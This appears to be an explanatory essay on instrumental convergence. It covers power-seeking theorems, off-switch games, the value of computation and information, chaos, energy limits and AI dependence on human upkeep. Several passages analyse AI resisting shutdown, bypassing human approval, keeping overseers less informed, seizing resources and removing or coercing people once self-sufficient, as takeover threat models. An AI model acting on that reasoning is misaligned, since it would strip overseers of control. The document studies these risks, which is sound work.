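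- The new version is still a permitted parameter.
- Two different rearrangements never produce the same version, even if they start from different ones.

If so, at least n times as many versions of θ favour B as favour A. The proof uses the swapping argument from the shutdown example but does not assume that the agent is optimal.

They show that seven decision rules meet the conditions if B contains n copies of A. An agent can take the best option, choose randomly among options tied for best, take the worst option, or favour better options without always taking the best. It can also take the best of a few randomly drawn options, satisfice, or pick at random from the top fraction of its options. More generally, the result covers any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities.

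Suppose a Pac-Man player has three possible outcomes, death by ghost, a cherry or an apple, and accepts any outcome with a utility of at least 3. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. In two of them, death has a utility of 0 and the player always survives. In the other four, death and one of the fruits are both acceptable and the player survives half the time, so death is never more likely than survival.

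The list includes agents that take the worst option. They tend to stay alive too, because the worst of the three outcomes is more often one of the two fruits than the ghost. The theorem therefore depends on the number of outcomes, which is usually larger for an agent that survives, and has little to do with intelligence. Like the earlier theorems, it also gives every arrangement the same weight.

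None of the seven rules has a lopsided default, and such a default can affect whether the theorem applies. If the utilities in the example with seizing and complying are swapped, complying is worth 1.2 and seizing 1.0. At β = 10, an AI with a 1% default probability of seizing complies with a probability of 93% before the swap and 99.9% after it. Neither arrangement makes it more likely to seize than to comply, so its rule isn't retargetable between the two options. At β = 50, it almost always takes whichever option is worth more, so its rule is retargetable. In this model, a lopsided enough default can exempt an agent from the theorem, but only while its optimisation is weak.

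Turner and Tadepalli make a related point about learning with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which points are very hard to find. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never got out of the first room, so no choice of rewards for the game's items could make it leave. A better explorer can learn to fetch a sword from another room if the sword earns a higher reward than the key in the first. They speculate that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable, since much of an algorithm's usefulness comes from being able to point it at different tasks. This is plausible, but an algorithm that people can point at many tasks may not be one they can point at every outcome. The theorem requires retargetability towards outcomes that need power, and Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that an agent may be retargetable only in its immediate actions. They also did not see how to apply the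 theorem to POMDPs with infinitely many states.

Trained agents don't get their goals at random, and the original theorems don't account for this either. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers all the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

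Suppose a trained agent is in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Training never included the states it can reach from there, so their rewards could be anything. If a goal makes shutting down optimal, we can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can reach and keep returning to. The new goal fits the training equally well, but the agent now does better by carrying on. If there are n such states, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals. That is at least three in four when n is 3, and at least 99% when n is 99.

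Krakovna and Kramar list what this requires. The agent must have learned a goal, and training must have picked that goal at random from the compatible ones. The world must be finite, and the agent must be unable to get from the new situation back to any situation from training. The agent must also care enough about the future. If a state is ten steps away and the agent can stay there, γ must be above about 0.82. No reward can be negative, because the agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can collect other rewards repeatedly. If every state had a reward of −1, the agent would do best to shut down immediately.

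The shutdown state also has to be new to the agent. If developers include shutdown in training, its reward can no longer be swapped, and the proof no longer works. The theorem is therefore a good argument for including shutdown in training. CoinRun also gives some reason to doubt that the goal is drawn at random, since training seems to favour some compatible goals over others. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent pursues its goal optimally, with a full view of the state. They replace the random goal with a partly trained one, but still leave out the computation that planning requires.

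None of the three results covers a trained agent that plans imperfectly and has habits. Still, the tendency to keep options open doesn't depend on perfect optimisation, so Ngo's objection to studying the optimum, which Turner came to accept, doesn't rule it out. The results don't establish how strong the tendency would be in an agent whose defaults and goals people have deliberately shaped.

### Why a limited agent would want more computing power

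Only limited agents gain anything from a faster computer, and theories of bounded rationality let us estimate how much. In the example where examining each option has a cost c, the net value of the best strategy is 1 − √(2c), or about 0.86 when c is 0.01. A computer ten times as fast reduces c to 0.001 and raises the net value to about 0.96. Another tenfold improvement raises it to about 0.99. These gains don't depend on what the options are or what the agent wants from them, so computing power is a good candidate for a convergent goal.

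The example also has diminishing returns. The first improvement is worth about 0.10, the second 0.03 and the third 0.01, so at some point more computing power isn't worth getting. How soon that happens depends on the task and the algorithm. A planner that checks every plan gains almost nothing from extra computing power. With two actions and two observations, going from five steps to six means checking 2^63 plans instead of 2^31, more than four billion times as many. An agent with a better method could get much more out of the same hardware. Complexity results therefore don't settle whether a limited agent would want a little more computing power or as much as it could get.

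A well-known story about a machine with this drive comes from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. In Turner's retelling, an AI that has to prove a mathematical conjecture turns the whole Earth into computing resources to maximise its chance of success. Turner uses the story to illustrate what a very capable optimiser might do, but it only works if the AI has limited computation and expects more hardware to help. An agent with unlimited computation would know at once whether a proof existed, so it would have no reason to convert the Earth.

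Limited computation makes more computing power useful, but an agent will pursue it only if it can represent its own limits and has some action that would relax them. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) points out that agents of the kind Ortega and Braun describe cannot reason about the cost of their computation. Something outside the agent interrupts its planning, and the resulting behaviour looks to an observer like a deliberate trade-off. In the example with the 1% default, raising β from 10 to 50 increases the value of the decision, after information costs, from about 1.01 to 1.11, but the AI has no way to notice that it would be better off. Likewise, a machine twice as fast could raise the mail sorter's best score from 0.25 to about 0.46, but the sorter will never try to get one.

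Designers may well give agents these abilities on purpose. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) defines agency as persistent, goal-directed computation under bounded resources, and counts runaway resource consumption among the recurring failures of deployed AI agents. An ordinary computer process has its limits set from outside, and operating systems do not represent the value of keeping it running. Foster treats this as a gap and argues that systems which pursue goals need budgets connected to those goals. Filling the gap should make agents less wasteful. It would also give them estimates of what more computation would achieve and what would be lost if they were switched off, both of which the mail sorter lacks.

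## Imperfect information: what an agent does when it cannot see everything

An agent has no use for a faster computer if its computation uses no time or resources, or for a camera if it always sees the full state. When part of the state is hidden, the agent has to work out what is probably true from the signals it gets, so better signals become useful.

### How a belief changes

An agent in a POMDP updates its belief state in two steps. It first uses the laws of the world, T, to predict how the state has probably changed since the last observation. It then uses O, the probability of each observation in each state, to shift its belief towards the states that make the new observation likely.

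In the original tiger problem, the tiger stays put while the agent listens, so the agent has nothing to predict. Suppose instead that the tiger has a 10% chance of changing doors at each step, before any new sound. An agent that is 85% sure the tiger is on the left must first lower that to 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 78%. If it then hears the tiger on the left again, it becomes about 95% sure, compared with 97% for a tiger that never moves. If it instead stops listening at 85%, it is only 61% sure after five steps.

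The update is reliable only if T and O are accurate. The agent in a POMDP knows both exactly, but a real agent may not. Suppose an agent thinks its hearing is 85% accurate when it is really 60% accurate, and the tiger does not move. After two matching sounds, the agent is 97% sure where the tiger is, but it is right only 69% of the time. It expects to gain 6.7 by opening the other door, but on average it loses about 24. Some AI models made a larger mistake of this kind in 2026, when they mistook real computer systems for simulated ones.

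### What a look is worth

Suppose the agent can also walk away from the doors for a score of 0, and the game ends once it leaves or opens one. If it knows nothing, it walks away, because opening a door scores −45 on average. With glass doors it would score 10, so the glass is worth 10 points. A single sound is worth nothing, because opening the safer-looking door would still score −6.5 on average, so the agent would walk away whatever it heard. Two sounds together are worth about 5 points, because they agree 74.5% of the time and opening the safer-looking door then scores 6.7 on average. With a microphone that is right 95% of the time, even one sound is worth 4.5 points.

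The general formula for the value of looking is

Σ Pr(o) · max over a of E[U(a) | o] − max over a of E[U(a)], summing over o

The value of an observation is the expected utility of choosing after it, minus the expected utility of choosing before it. This value can't be negative, because the agent is free to ignore what it sees. It is positive if some possible result would lead the agent to a better choice.

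We can estimate how often seeing the state is useful by counting goals, as Turner and colleagues did. Suppose there are k equally likely states and n actions, and each goal assigns a random utility to every combination of the two. Seeing the state doesn't help only if the same action is best in every state, which is true for one goal in n^(k−1). That is half of all goals with two states and two actions, and one in a billion with ten of each.

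Knowledge is therefore a convergent goal in much the same sense as staying switched on. The count shows only that most agents would make an observation if it used no resources. They may still decline one that uses many, as in the earlier example of inspecting a region before stripping it. But only a limited agent has reason to acquire sensors, records and other people's data, as is also true of computing power.

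### The theorems without a full view of the state

Turner had expected extending his theorems beyond MDPs to be very hard, but he worked out the basics in half an hour of conversation and concluded that the theorems had never really been about MDPs. They concern any agent that assigns each outcome a utility and picks, from a finite set of gambles over outcomes, the one with the highest expected utility.

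In his example, an agent watches a black-and-white image through a webcam and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips pixel 1 at the first step, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards affects what the webcam shows. If it flips pixel 2, it stays in control. With a two-by-two-pixel image, it can then produce 4^49 (about 3 × 10^29) different sequences of images, compared with only one if it dies.

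If the agent's utility depends on the whole sequence of images, at most about one in 3 × 10^29 rearrangements of any goal favours dying, by the same swapping argument as in the shutdown example. For images of 100 by 100 pixels, the figure is one in 10^196.

The tendency is weaker if rewards attach to single images and the agent cares about its average reward in the long run, because then only the image it ends up with matters. Turner counts 16 possible final images after survival and one after death, so at least 16 rearrangements in 17 favour survival. (That seems slightly too high. The agent has to flip exactly one pixel at every step, so only eight of the 16 images can appear at step 50, and the share should be 8 in 9.)

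The tendency disappears for goals that rank full histories of actions and observations. A dead agent in this model still chooses pixels, although its choices have no effect, and each sequence of choices counts as a separate outcome. Death and survival therefore lead to the same number of outcomes, so neither has an advantage. Turner expects the best behaviour for a typical goal of this kind to look like random twitching.

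| What the goal ranks | Outcomes after death | Outcomes after survival | Rearrangements that favour survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences of observations | 1 | About 3 × 10^29 | Almost all |
| Final states | 1 | 8 (Turner counts 16) | At least 8 in 9 |
| Sequences of actions and observations | About 3 × 10^29 | About 3 × 10^29 | Half |

In a world with reversible dynamics, the complete present state determines everything that happened before, including what the agent did. If the agent sees that complete state, every sequence of actions produces its own sequence of observations. A goal about observations is then as fine-grained as a goal about actions, and instrumental convergence disappears. If the agent sees only part of the state, different actions can look the same to it, and instrumental convergence can return. So in this framework perfect information doesn't create power-seeking,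 and in a reversible world it removes power-seeking, which is the opposite of what critics who blame the alarming theorems on perfect information would have expected.

The result doesn't mean that better sensors would make an AI harmless. Most goals in such a world would depend on tiny traces, such as the exact position of each speck of dust that a dead machine's twitching had disturbed, and nobody would give an AI a goal like that. A goal such as having coffee on the table treats a vast number of states as equally good, however clearly the agent sees them, so survival regains its advantage. The result also relies on the dead agent's twitching. If a machine that was switched off could only do nothing, survival would lead to far more outcomes even for goals about actions.

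Chance can also stop the theorems from applying. If every option on one side leads to three equally likely histories, and every option on the other side leads to two, no rearrangement can turn one kind of option into the other, so the swapping argument fails.

The extension still leaves out the computation needed to maximise expected utility, although the agent has to pick the best of up to 10^196 sequences. But something similar happens in chess programs with a limited search. A program that gives every position a random score plays better the further it looks ahead, which chess programmers call the Beal effect. The best of many random scores is usually higher than the best of a few, so the program tends to choose positions with many available moves, and those tend to be good positions in chess. A program that looks only one move ahead doesn't have this preference.

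### The human as a source of information

Turner's agents know exactly what they want, but the robot in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) tries to maximise a person's utility without being sure what she wants. The robot has a plan and three choices. It can bypass the off switch and carry out the plan, propose the plan and wait while she decides whether to switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

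Suppose the plan is worth +1 to her with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If she always decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.9, because she stops the plan whenever it would do harm. If she makes the wrong decision at a rate e, waiting is worth

0.9 · (1 − e) − 0.2 · e = 0.9 − 1.1e

The robot therefore defers only if e is below about 18%.

The person's decision gives the robot information about whether the plan is good, much as the microphone gives information in the tiger problem. A robot never loses by consulting someone who makes no mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has a negative value. Consulting her helps only if her decision is linked to the quality of the plan. A robot that expected the switch to go off at random would gain nothing by leaving it connected.

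The robot tolerates the most mistakes when acting and switching itself off look equally good, and fewer as one of them becomes clearly better:

| Probability that the plan is good | Best choice without asking | The robot defers if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Switch itself off (0) | 33% |
| 67% | Either (0) | 50% |
| 90% | Act (0.7) | 18% |
| 99% | Act (0.97) | 2% |

A robot that is certain what a person wants defers to that person only if they never make mistakes. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

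A single error rate is a crude description of people, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. In the example with a 90% chance of a good plan, suppose the person wrongly blocks a good plan 12% of the time but allows a harmful one only 2% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 0.79, and the robot defers.

Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then ask about everything or choose badly. The loss is greater when the robot has more options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that in their model the person is the robot's only source of information. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, find out for itself whether the plan was good, and then decide. With a human who errs 5% of the time, waiting is worth 0.845. An inspection that revealed whether the plan was good would be better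 than waiting if it reduced the payoff by less than 0.055. A robot with good enough sensors might therefore stop deferring even though its only goal is still to do what the person wants.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a step in which the robot learns the person's preferences from her choices. In their example, it learns how much butter she likes in risotto from her choices between two amounts, first in eight comparisons and then in 30. They assume she sometimes chooses wrongly, especially between similar options, and show that the robot must be uncertain about her utility if it is to leave the switch alone. Some of that uncertainty can remain however many rankings she provides, because she is only saying which risotto she prefers, not by how much.

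### When the human and the AI see different things

In the original game, the human knows everything that the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The human still chooses rationally, and the human and the AI still want the same thing, but each sees only part of the situation.

Their main example concerns a program for deleting files. The human knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the AI knows whether the program uses legacy or modern code. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the program is worth 0, and running it is worth:

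| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crashes the computer) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the AI always asks before running the program, the human learns nothing from the question. With version 1.0 she expects −1 from running it and refuses, while with version 2.0 she expects +2 and agrees. The average result is 1. The two do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She can then infer from the question that the code is modern, and agrees only if she has version 2.0. The average rises to 7/4, close to the 2 they would get if they could see everything.

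So even when the human is perfectly rational, the best policy can involve bypassing her, which never happens in the original game. Part of the original result still holds, because the AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything the AI knows, even if neither of them knows the full state. If the AI knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer.

Between these extremes, changes that might be expected to make the AI defer more can make it defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, a human who sees only the first digit does best if the AI always asks. If she can see the full version number, the best policy has the AI run one kind of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the AI defers less. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which the AI defers less after it loses information, and games in which an AI that always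 deferred almost never does once it can send one more message.

When the human and the AI both play optimally, extra information never lowers their payoff. But if the human draws no conclusion from the fact that the AI has asked, giving her more information can make the result worse. An AI working in her interest could then have a reason to keep her less informed.

In the game, an AI that skips approval helps the human, because the payoffs include everything she cares about. The danger is that a real payoff function would leave something out. The model also assumes that both sides find the best pair of policies, however much computation that takes. Garber and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard. They don't know how often cases like these come up in practice.

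An AI may also fail to consult someone because it expects her to ignore the warning. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot about to lift an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, but the operator can't see this. She thinks there is a 70% chance that the lift is safe and worth 430, and a 30% chance that it is hazardous and worth −840, so she expects a gain of 49 and would approve it. The robot predicts that asking her would reduce the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so it lifts the item and the stack falls.

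The failure disappears if the operator understands that the robot asks only when it has seen a hazard. The robot doesn't know exactly what she values, and thinks there is a 50% chance that she would want to stop the lift. Asking about a known hazard is then worth 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320, or 96 on average over all lifts. Tong shows that the operator can also learn over repeated rounds, either from the accidents or from the robot's willingness to accept a loss in order to ask. In this example, more deference would require both the operator and the robot to update their beliefs correctly.

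### What no agent can predict

Better sensors and more computation can't remove all uncertainty. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so a slightly wrong measurement soon leads to a completely wrong forecast. The weather is the standard example. Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that detailed simulations do worse than guessing from historical averages after about ten days.

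Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown to the size of the disks. A player who can locate the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Locating it a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine bounces.

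The research group AI Impacts, which published both essays, applied this to several arguments about AI risk. Neurons can behave chaotically, on a timescale of less than a second according to its *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). Even a perfect copy of someone's brain would soon stop matching the original wherever its behaviour was chaotic. That makes it harder for an AI to manipulate people by simulating them and testing what works. Chaos also rules out plans in which one odd remark sets off a long chain of events ending in world domination, although AI Impacts concedes that few people's worries depend on such plans.

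The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reaches a similar conclusion about society, mainly because the necessary data don't exist. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* summarises his working paper, which responds to people who think AI could make central economic planning work. Sunstein describes a contest in which 160 teams used years of data on families with unmarried parents to predict what would happen to them. The best-known methods did only slightly better than chance. He argues that an AI planner would fail for the same reason as earlier planners, because lives and markets depend on too many interacting causes.

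Sunstein grants that an AI could forecast better than people in some areas, and might give accurate probabilities for outcomes it couldn't predict exactly. This matters for AI risk because an agent that maximises expected utility needs only probabilities. The tiger problem has an optimal policy even though the agent never becomes certain. A planner that sets every price in an economy needs much more knowledge than a machine that needs to prevail in a few important conflicts.

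### Predicting better than everyone else

The usual reply to the chaos argument is that an AI only has to predict better than its rivals. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that the same limits apply to people, who still plan and make progress. Anyone claiming that chaos would protect us would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding. AI Impacts itself expects intelligence to give some advantage even under chaos, so it doubts Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's argument that people helped by narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence over long-term goals.

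How much a small advantage helps depends on how often the agent can use it. An agent that wins 55% of even bets has about an 82% chance of being ahead after 100 independent bets, and a 99.9% chance after 1,000. But if it has to stake everything on one bet, it has a 45% chance of losing everything. Slightly better predictions might therefore let an AI gradually outcompete people in markets or politics, but do little to reduce the risk that a single attempt to seize control would fail.

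An agent can also avoid or control what it can't predict. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* observed that good pinball players keep the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. A double pendulum normally swings chaotically, but engineers can hold it upright by vibrating it fast enough. This kind of control usually requires the agent to keep watching and correcting, so chaos gives it another reason to want sensors and to stay switched on. Another commenter noted that opponents who react faster can cancel the agent's small interventions, and can make themselves harder to predict by acting partly at random.

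Forecasting contests give some idea of how AI systems compare with people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The best system, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets. The comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024 and an adjustment for the different questions asked since then.

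*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a more direct comparison on the forecasting site Metaculus. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. In the summer of 2026, individual professionals still took the top four places, but only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

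AI systems also held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, when de Neufville (2026) wrote *Tetlock Among the Machines* in late August, before the contest ended. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

In these results, the best AI systems forecast roughly as well as the best people, so the large advantage assumed in the reply to the chaos argument has not yet appeared in forecasting. However, the gap closed within about a year, and nothing in the results suggests that progress will stop at parity. On some questions, there may be less room to improve beyond parity. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined ForecastBench's questions from prediction markets, where entrants receive the current market price,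 and found that none of the 527 forecasters tested, human or AI, reliably beat that price. The events may be inherently hard to predict, or the price may already reflect most of what the forecasters know.

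## Entropy and upkeep: what keeps a machine running

A common objection to idealised agent models is that an agent needs a working machine to observe and plan, and entropy would eventually stop any real machine. "Entropy" here refers to three different problems: computing turns energy into heat, components make random errors, and parts wear out. More power makes up for the energy lost as heat, and redundant copies make up for most of the errors. Wear makes a machine depend on repairs, which people currently do.

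### The least energy a computation can use

Erasing a bit means forcing something that could have been a 0 or a 1 into one known state. The disorder that disappears from the memory has to go somewhere, and it leaves as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum in 1961:

energy per erased bit ≥ k · T · ln 2

Here T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature (300 kelvin), the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit, so one joule could in principle erase about 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

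The best logic gates typically give off 10^5 times the minimum heat, according to *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026). *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a range of 10^3 to 10^6 times the minimum for each switch. For a whole token of text (a word or part of one), the second paper estimates a gap of 10^19 to 10^20, because a language model performs around 10^12 arithmetic operations per token and each operation erases many bits. Software accounts for part of this larger gap, since a better algorithm would need fewer operations.

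*Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains that any computation finished in a finite time uses more energy than Landauer's minimum, and that faster computations use more than slower ones. Refrigerating the machine doesn't reduce the total energy needed. At 30 kelvin, erasing a bit takes a tenth of the energy it takes at room temperature, but an ideal refrigerator uses nine times that smaller amount to pump the heat back into the room. Only a computer in naturally cold surroundings, such as deep space, would use less energy overall.

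The physical limit is too low to restrain an AI. In the earlier example of an AI that can seize resources or comply, moving from a 1% chance of seizing to near certainty took 4.6 units of information, which requires only about 2 × 10^-20 joules at the limit. The energy an AI uses to plan depends almost entirely on its chips and algorithms.

### Whether efficiency rules out a sudden takeover

Jacob Cannell, who has written extensively on the brain's efficiency, uses these limits to argue against a picture of AI takeover that he attributes to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, an AI slightly smarter than people runs on ordinary hardware and quickly makes itself many orders of magnitude more capable. Cannell accepts that AI can far surpass people, but not that it can do so overnight. He argues that the improvement has to come from better software, better chips from existing factories,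 or a wholly new way of making things, such as nanotechnology. He thinks the brain already does close to the best possible with its energy, chipmakers are running out of room to shrink their circuits, and nanotechnology would have no large advantage over biology. He also thinks that buying, renting or hacking into more hardware would be too slow to provide even a tenfold increase.

The most direct reply to the argument that energy inefficiency limits AI is that an AI could compensate with size, by building a brain as big as a factory. Its danger depends on its total capability rather than its capability per watt, just as a nuclear bomb is dangerous even though an antimatter bomb would be far more efficient.

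*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that the brain performs roughly 30 to 3,000 times as many operations per joule as AI chips do in sustained use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so chips matching its rate of operations would need 600 watts to 60 kilowatts. A one-gigawatt power station could then run between 16,000 and 1.6 million such systems. Operations aren't the same as intelligence, but it is hard to see how inefficiency on this scale would keep AI weak.

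Cannell's argument is stronger as a claim about speed. If an AI needs power stations and chip factories to become much more capable, it has to get them from people first, which takes years and is hard to hide. The argument is weaker for software, because a better algorithm needs no new factory. *Photons = Tokens* notes that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released a leading model in January 2025 that cost about a tenth as much to run as its rivals. One tenfold gain doesn't show that many more would follow within days, but the brain's efficiency doesn't rule that out.

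### Voting among copies

The simplest protection against random errors is the kind of vote that Hobson suggested. If each of three copies of a computation is wrong with an independent probability p, the majority is wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

When p is 1%, this is about 0.03%. With five copies it is about 0.001%. (If each copy is wrong more often than it is right, voting makes matters worse.)

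Shared faults limit how much the extra copies help. If a design flaw makes every copy wrong at the same time once in 500 times, the error rate is about 0.23% with three copies and 0.2% with five, and more copies can't bring it below 0.2%. Someone has to find the flaw, which may not show up as a disagreement between the copies.

### How often large AI clusters fail

AI companies train their largest models on clusters of many thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Usually every chip has to wait for all the others at each step, so one fault can stop the whole job. If each of N parts lasts L years on average, the first failure comes after about L/N years. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs whose network links last five years on average, the first link would fail in less than half an hour.

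*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the best-known figures on interruptions during AI training. Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. It traced about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) counted 17 failures in 55 days on 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate on Meta's largest clusters at one failure every 18 minutes.

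| Cluster | Time between failures | GPU-years per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 504 GPUs (*From Detection to Recovery*) | 3.2 days | 4.5 |
| About 16,000 GPUs (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | 3.1 hours | 5.8 |
| About 100,000 GPUs (Salpekar and colleagues) | 18 minutes | 3.4 |

These studies count failures differently, and the GPU itself isn't always at fault. Still, the last column varies much less than the middle one. Large clusters fail often mainly because they have so many parts.

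At 100,000 GPUs, restarting takes about ten minutes, which would leave eight minutes of every 18 for training, or 44%. Salpekar and colleagues therefore split the cluster into replicas, so the others can keep training while one recovers. This cuts the stall to three minutes and raises the useful share of time to 80%. The replicas are there to keep the work going, unlike the extra copies in a vote, which catch mistakes.

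Meta's clusters also had faults that many parts shared. In a job on about 32,000 GPUs, a firmware bug caused a growing number of drives to stop accepting new data. Replacing a drive with a spare running the same firmware would not have removed the bug.

Silent data corruption, in which a chip gets a wrong answer and reports no error, is harder to deal with. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that this happened every week or two while training its Gemini models. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, engineers traced 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers to seven servers, and some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values. Engineers now look for such servers by running identical training steps on many machines and comparing the results, because a faulty server might repeat its mistake if it reran the calculation.

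Failures clustered in Lablup's system too. Three of its 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job, often because it had become slow. Clustering helps operators, who can prevent many failures by removing a few bad servers, but it undermines calculations that treat failures as independent.

### Restarting is not repairing

Only three of the Llama 3 interruptions needed significant manual work, and automation handled the rest. The automation restarts the training job, on other servers if necessary, but it doesn't repair broken servers, so its success isn't evidence that AI hardware can already maintain itself.

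*Leto* (2026) separates failures after which training can resume on the same hardware from those that first require a reset, repair or replacement. Restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, while a study of 256 GPUs found that restarting the training processes could resolve 73%. Software can also reset a chip, so only some of the remaining failures need a technician. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of monthly hardware failure rates of 2–5%, with many failures needing repair by the manufacturer.

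If every such failure were permanent and nobody replaced the failed machines, a cluster losing 2% of its remaining machines a month would have 78% left after a year and 30% after five years. At 5% a month, it would have 54% left after a year and 5% after five. An AI that needed only a small part of its hardware might therefore run for years without replacements, but the number of working machines would keep falling.

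### When removing people is self-defeating

Suppose a machine has a 1% chance of failing permanently in each period while people maintain it, and a 10% chance if it has to maintain itself. A system with a constant failure probability p lasts 1/p periods on average, so this one lasts 100 periods with people and ten without them. If it values every period of running equally, getting rid of people would reduce the total value it can expect by 90%. The loss would shrink as the machine got better at repairing itself, but it would remain as long as the failure rate without people was above 1%.

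People may also switch the machine off, which changes the comparison:

| Situation | Average life with people | Average life without people |
|---|---|---|
| People never switch it off | 100 periods | 10 periods |
| People switch it off with probability 3% a period | 25 periods | 10 periods |
| People switch it off with probability 15% a period | 6 periods | 10 periods |
| People never switch it off, and its own repairs cut the failure rate to 0.5% | 100 periods | 200 periods |

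The machine's objective might also include how much it achieves in each period. If it could achieve more than ten times as much per period without people, it would do better to remove them even in the top row, because the gain would outweigh the risk, as in the earlier example of stripping a region.

The machine's dependence on people needn't last. Suppose its failure rate without them starts at 10% per period and halves every five periods as it learns to make repairs. If it removes people at once, it has a 38% chance of still running after 20 periods. If it keeps them for those 20 periods while it learns, the chance is 82%, and by then its own repairs are better than theirs, so a patient machine would wait. Its dependence therefore gives people time, but how much depends on how fast machines learn to replace them.

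### How close AI is to maintaining itself

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR and edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposed the name "self-sufficient AI population" for this milestone. It means a set of AI systems, together with their chips, factories, power supply and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to keep the power on and maintain the buildings, and eventually mine quartz, make silicon wafers and etch new chips. Cotra thinks such a population could exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

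Cotra points out that misaligned AIs would need to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, or they would stop running. But they might take control much earlier and still rely on people for physical work, perhaps manipulating or coercing them to do it. The AIs' dependence on people is therefore a stronger safeguard against extinction than against the loss of human freedom.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about when AIs could do without people. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, gives a median of 50 years, with less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. His main reason is that physical technology spreads slowly even once it works. Six years ago he saw delivery robots that seemed ready to be everywhere, and they still aren't. He also doubts that AIs would have the necessary knowledge. He thinks that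 if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the expertise is in people's heads. Cotra answers that companies will train AIs on those skills, because chip production is a bottleneck and automating it would be very profitable. She adds that more capable AIs could work out the rest by trial and error.

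They also disagree about what holds back today's humanoid robots. Cotra suspects it is mostly poor AI, which companies are improving quickly. Lee puts more weight on clumsy hands, short battery life and breakdowns. Even with good AI, a robot isn't much use if its elbow motor fails after a week.

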